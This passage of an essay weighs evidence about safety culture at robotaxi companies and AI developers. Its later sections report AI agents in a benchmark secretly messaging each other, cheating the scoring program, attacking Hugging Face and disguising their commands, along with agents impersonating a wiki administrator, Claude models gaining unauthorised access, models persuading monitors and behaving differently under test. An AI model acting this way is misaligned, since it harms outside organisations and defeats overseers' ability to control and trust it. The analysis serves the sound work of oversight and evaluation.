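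On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA the same day. Its candour compares well with Cruise's conduct, but a company that reports a problem promptly may not repair it properly.

### Tesla

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to supervise. That October, it said the service had covered more than 250,000 miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would only support the claim that the death rate is at most one per 83,000 miles. Showing that reported injuries are no more common than with human drivers would take 3.9 million miles without an injury.

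Tesla has to report crashes to NHTSA, but it asked the agency to keep its descriptions of them confidential. The descriptions were blacked out in the public versions of its early robotaxi reports. The IIHS researchers needed those descriptions to separate real crashes from scrapes, and they want NHTSA to prohibit companies from withholding an entire description.

In July 2026, IIHS said that only Waymo voluntarily published its driverless mileage, so researchers cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla does publish safety figures for the driver-assistance system in its ordinary cars, but those cars have a human driver who can correct the software's mistakes.

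Withholding this information leaves Tesla's robotaxis without a public record that could replace trust in the company, but it does not show that Tesla's cars are dangerous.

### Koopman's criticisms and Waymo's reply

Koopman accepts that robotaxis should crash less than human drivers, but thinks the industry treats this as the only measure of safety. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that automation cuts American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would consider this acceptable. Koopman calls such patterns "risk hot spots" and wants separate limits on them, so that a company cannot offset extra danger to pedestrians with extra protection for passengers.

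He also objects to Waymo's standard of "absence of unreasonable risk". Regulators usually order a recall when they can identify a particular defect. A fleet that drove like 18-year-olds might have no such defect and still crash far more than the average driver.

Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, complain of "promised fixes that don't really work". They want companies to explain what caused each incident, what they are doing about it and whether the incidents are becoming rarer, preferably on a public dashboard. They also argue that developers will never find every rare situation in advance, so a car has to recognise when it cannot handle a situation and get help from a person who can act in time.

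Waymo answers some of these points on its safety site. It says that it uses its approval process and safety case, not crash statistics, to show that the cars are safe enough, and that anyone can download the crash data and repeat the calculations. It cites RAND's finding that deploying early, rather than waiting for perfect technology, would save lives. It also reports simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

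The simulations are some evidence about deaths, though they cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only a computer would cause. RAND's argument is stronger for Waymo today than it was for the industry in 2017, because Waymo has shown that its cars have fewer injury crashes. But stopping for school buses would not mean giving up that benefit. In its reply, Waymo also directs readers from the public crash data to an approval process whose targets they can't see. Koopman's proposed dashboard would fill part of that gap, and Waymo could publish one for school buses without revealing how its software works.

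### Ranking the companies in advance

Anyone who followed Bryant Walker Smith's advice to look for early breaches of trust would have had reason to distrust Uber more than a year before Herzberg's death. In December 2016, Uber began testing in San Francisco without the permit that California required. One of its cars ran a red light on the first day, and Uber blamed the human operator. The *New York Times* reported two months later that, according to internal documents, the car had been driving itself.

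Cruise would have been harder to judge. In spring 2023, one of its cars hit the back of a San Francisco bus, and within weeks the company recalled the software in 300 vehicles. An assessor might reasonably have concluded from this that Cruise corrected its mistakes. But its advertising was boastful, and the fire department had complained about robotaxis getting in the way. In August, California's utilities commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless rides across the city at all hours. Eight days later, the state's motor vehicle department asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine.

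Ranking the three companies by their openness about mileage and crashes would put Waymo first, and its later record supports that ranking. But an assessor who guessed would have had a one in six chance of getting the order right. It is also easier to see which signs mattered once the results are known. And openness may be a result of good performance, since a company with few crashes has more reason to publish its data.

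Crash data might have distinguished Cruise from Waymo without any judgement about culture. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, nearly all of them in 2023. That autumn, Cruise said it had driven more than five million driverless miles, which implies about eight crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate in San Francisco that year was 2.4. Cruise may have driven on harder streets or at worse times, and it was probably not the main cause of most of its crashes. Still, a gap that large would have justified a closer look before the commission's vote. Regulators had the crash reports, but no federal rule required companies to publish their mileage, and the IIHS count did not appear until 2026.

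## Developers of general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of the harms people fear most from them have never happened, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or working against its developer's attempts to control it. A robotaxi company can measure ordinary crashes while it waits for enough data on deaths, but AI developers have no accident rate to compare with a human one. There is also no agreed tolerable rate for the worst outcomes.

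In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. An assessor can't put "low" into Bayes' theorem, because it might mean one chance in 100 a year or one in 10,000.

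### What laws and frameworks require

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". A code of practice from July 2025 offers them a way to comply. Its safety chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant to only a small number of providers, calls for them to promote a "healthy risk culture".

ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists some of the code's examples: leaders who set the tone, staff who are independent enough to assess risks without bias, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers respond to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds regular notices about whistleblower protection and freedom to challenge decisions. Another example in the code is an anonymous survey showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. A company can show that it took such measures more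 easily than it can show that they worked, as was true of the Norwegian rail administration.

The Code of Practice is optional, and companies may show compliance in other ways. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, examine models or order recalls began on 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties did.

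California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects staff who warn of catastrophic risks. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, so they are lagging indicators. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies therefore have some room to decide that they need not report a near miss.

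Anthropic supported SB 53 but has since shared a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among several criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin also objected that the latest version of Anthropic's safety framework drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. But an argument like Positive Trust Balance relies on the developer's commitments, which are worth less if the developer can rewrite them.

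### METR's review of Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and examines companies' claims about risk. In October 2026, three of its staff assessed Anthropic's case that the models it had on 15 July were unlikely to cause a catastrophe (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

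Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk is low because the models are unlikely to be good at doing harmful things unnoticed, they are unlikely to be severely misaligned without Anthropic knowing, and safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining danger. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

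The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, summarises their reasons. Anthropic had used a benchmark to estimate whether a model could evade the company's monitoring, but the benchmark left out some tactics that models later used in real incidents, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Some of those incidents also fitted a kind of misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely.

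The reason a risk is rated low matters as much as the rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model that can cause one, tries to, and gets past the safeguards, and that the chances of these are 1%, 10% and 50%. The overall risk is one in 2,000. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises to one in 40. Developers are trying to make their models more capable, so limited capability is the only one of the three protections they expect to lose.

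The internal report also contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought that the monitoring was weaker than public information suggested, and that two of the ways a model could sabotage safety research were more dangerous. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld and test its monitoring with end-to-end attacks.

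Anthropic disclosed one serious lapse in the public report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic. Tests of the filters would not have revealed this, because they measure only how well the filters work when switched on.

METR published two more assessments on 5 November, this time with much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. Its readers therefore have to trust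 METR's judgement much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Events at OpenAI in 2026 partially test whether an AI developer notices danger and corrects it. In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym on AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks autonomously. Some of the benchmark's tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that should have been isolated from one another began leaving messages in a shared software repository on 8 July. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat the program that scored their work. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that began on 11 July. They were apparently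 trying to learn how the scoring worked.

OpenAI may have had a warning. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had earlier taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and that some posed as its administrator in late May. This became public only in September, although OpenAI seems to have known for many months. If staff knew by early July, then ExploitGym ran without effective isolation even though they had already seen agents find an unauthorised way to work together.

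OpenAI has also described earlier incidents during training, and a compromise of its own infrastructure after the attack on Hugging Face. METR did not investigate either, so its report covers only some of the incidents OpenAI could have learned from.

OpenAI's later conduct was better. It let METR's investigators in on 29 July, extended their visit from two days to six, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that, to improve safety, they had slowed down reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Slowing training is a bigger sacrifice for a company than adopting a new policy. But METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or planned fixes, so it cannot show whether OpenAI removed the causes.

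### A resignation at OpenAI

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company. On 3 October he published an essay in *The Atlantic* arguing that OpenAI's culture was broken. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he wants AI developers to work with the rigour of nuclear plants.

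OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

Robinson's criticism applies to any developer that relies on feedback from the field. Staged deployment limits the harm from self-driving cars because a hundred cars can injure only a limited number of people. It gives less protection when a few hundred agents can break into another company's systems during a test, before anyone has decided to release the model. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only.

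OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had also delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Both sides could be right, since a company can improve steadily and still fall short of what its models require. Robinson was close to the evidence, but without a staff survey like the one Boeing ran in 2016, outsiders can't tell how many of his colleagues agree with him.

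### Models that suspect a test

Test results are a weaker guide to behaviour in use for an AI model than for a jet engine. The engine responds to a bird strike in the same way whether or not it is being tested, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects a test.

Suppose a model completes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. The zero-failure rule then supports a claim that it misbehaves at most about once in 330 such situations. But if a misaligned model would behave well whenever it suspected a test, and it suspected one 90% of the time, only 100 of the tests would be informative. The claim would weaken to about one in 33, and the developer would need 10,000 tests to get back to one in 330. A real developer would not know how often the model suspected a test, because it might do so without saying so in its reasoning. The example assumes the worst case, since a model that mentions a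 test may act no differently because of it.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face cheated even though they knew they were being tested, so test awareness does not always hide bad behaviour. It can also make a model more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

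Anthropic's risk report listed among its limitations the possibility that a model recognized it was being tested without this being detected. Admitting the problem is a good sign about the company, but does not make the test results more informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents could all become less reliable. A developer needs all three to notice and correct dangers.

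### Comparison with aviation

Airliners change slowly enough that lessons from older designs still apply to new ones. METR's October review appeared 97 days after the date it covered, which is a long delay for AI, though not for aircraft. Anthropic also acknowledged in its risk report that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A good record for one model is therefore weak evidence about a larger successor.

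AI models gain service experience quickly, but that experience is hard to interpret. METR (2026) relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident when it reviewed the risks of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Six weeks without a major incident would support only the claim that such incidents happen no more than about once every two weeks. Counting conversations instead of weeks would support a much stronger claim, but that claim would apply mostly to ordinary conversations.

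The record of incidents was also incomplete. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, before METR's outside review, but nobody found it until August. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed it. Staff found it while collecting material for METR, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Aviation has shared channels for reporting near misses, and AI developers have many of their own to report. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major companies, according to The Decoder, and wants developers to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Reporting alone may not be enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to models' willingness to do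 harm in pursuit of a narrow task, two problems the company had already described in documents about earlier models.

Investigators of AI incidents have one advantage over crash investigators, because they can read agents' written reasoning and run further experiments on the models. But in about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts that METR evaluated, agents successfully disguised some of the commands they ran. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

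Outside access has improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have roughly the same access as its own risk team. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in agreed categories and has the final say on what falls into them. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

Gyges (2026) rejects that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. INPO's peer reviewers could not close a plant either, but they had the backing of an insurer and a regulator, whereas METR has mostly depended on companies inviting it in. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and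 any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing. METR also admitted that, when writing up the Hugging Face investigation, it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

### Whether the practices transfer

Robinson and Amodei disagree about how well AI companies are doing, but both want them to borrow from older industries. The 2026 incidents give this view some support, since many of their immediate causes were familiar engineering faults, such as a misconfigured network and poor isolation between programs. Independent checks and incident reports have helped other industries find faults like these. Amodei also argues that a responsible company at the front of the field can raise standards for everyone else.

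Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may also do well on alignment benchmarks because it learned in training to game them. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that other researchers can help interpret it.

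Aviation regulators accept DO-178C without knowing how much each objective contributes to safety, but they have decades of safe flights with software that met the standard. An auditor could confirm that an AI developer had followed its safety framework perfectly, but would have no comparable record showing that the framework works.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture. If Anthropic's methods can handle the dangers, the company could plausibly become careful enough. If the dangers go well beyond what those methods can handle, Mowshowitz thinks the outlook is grim whichever company builds the models.
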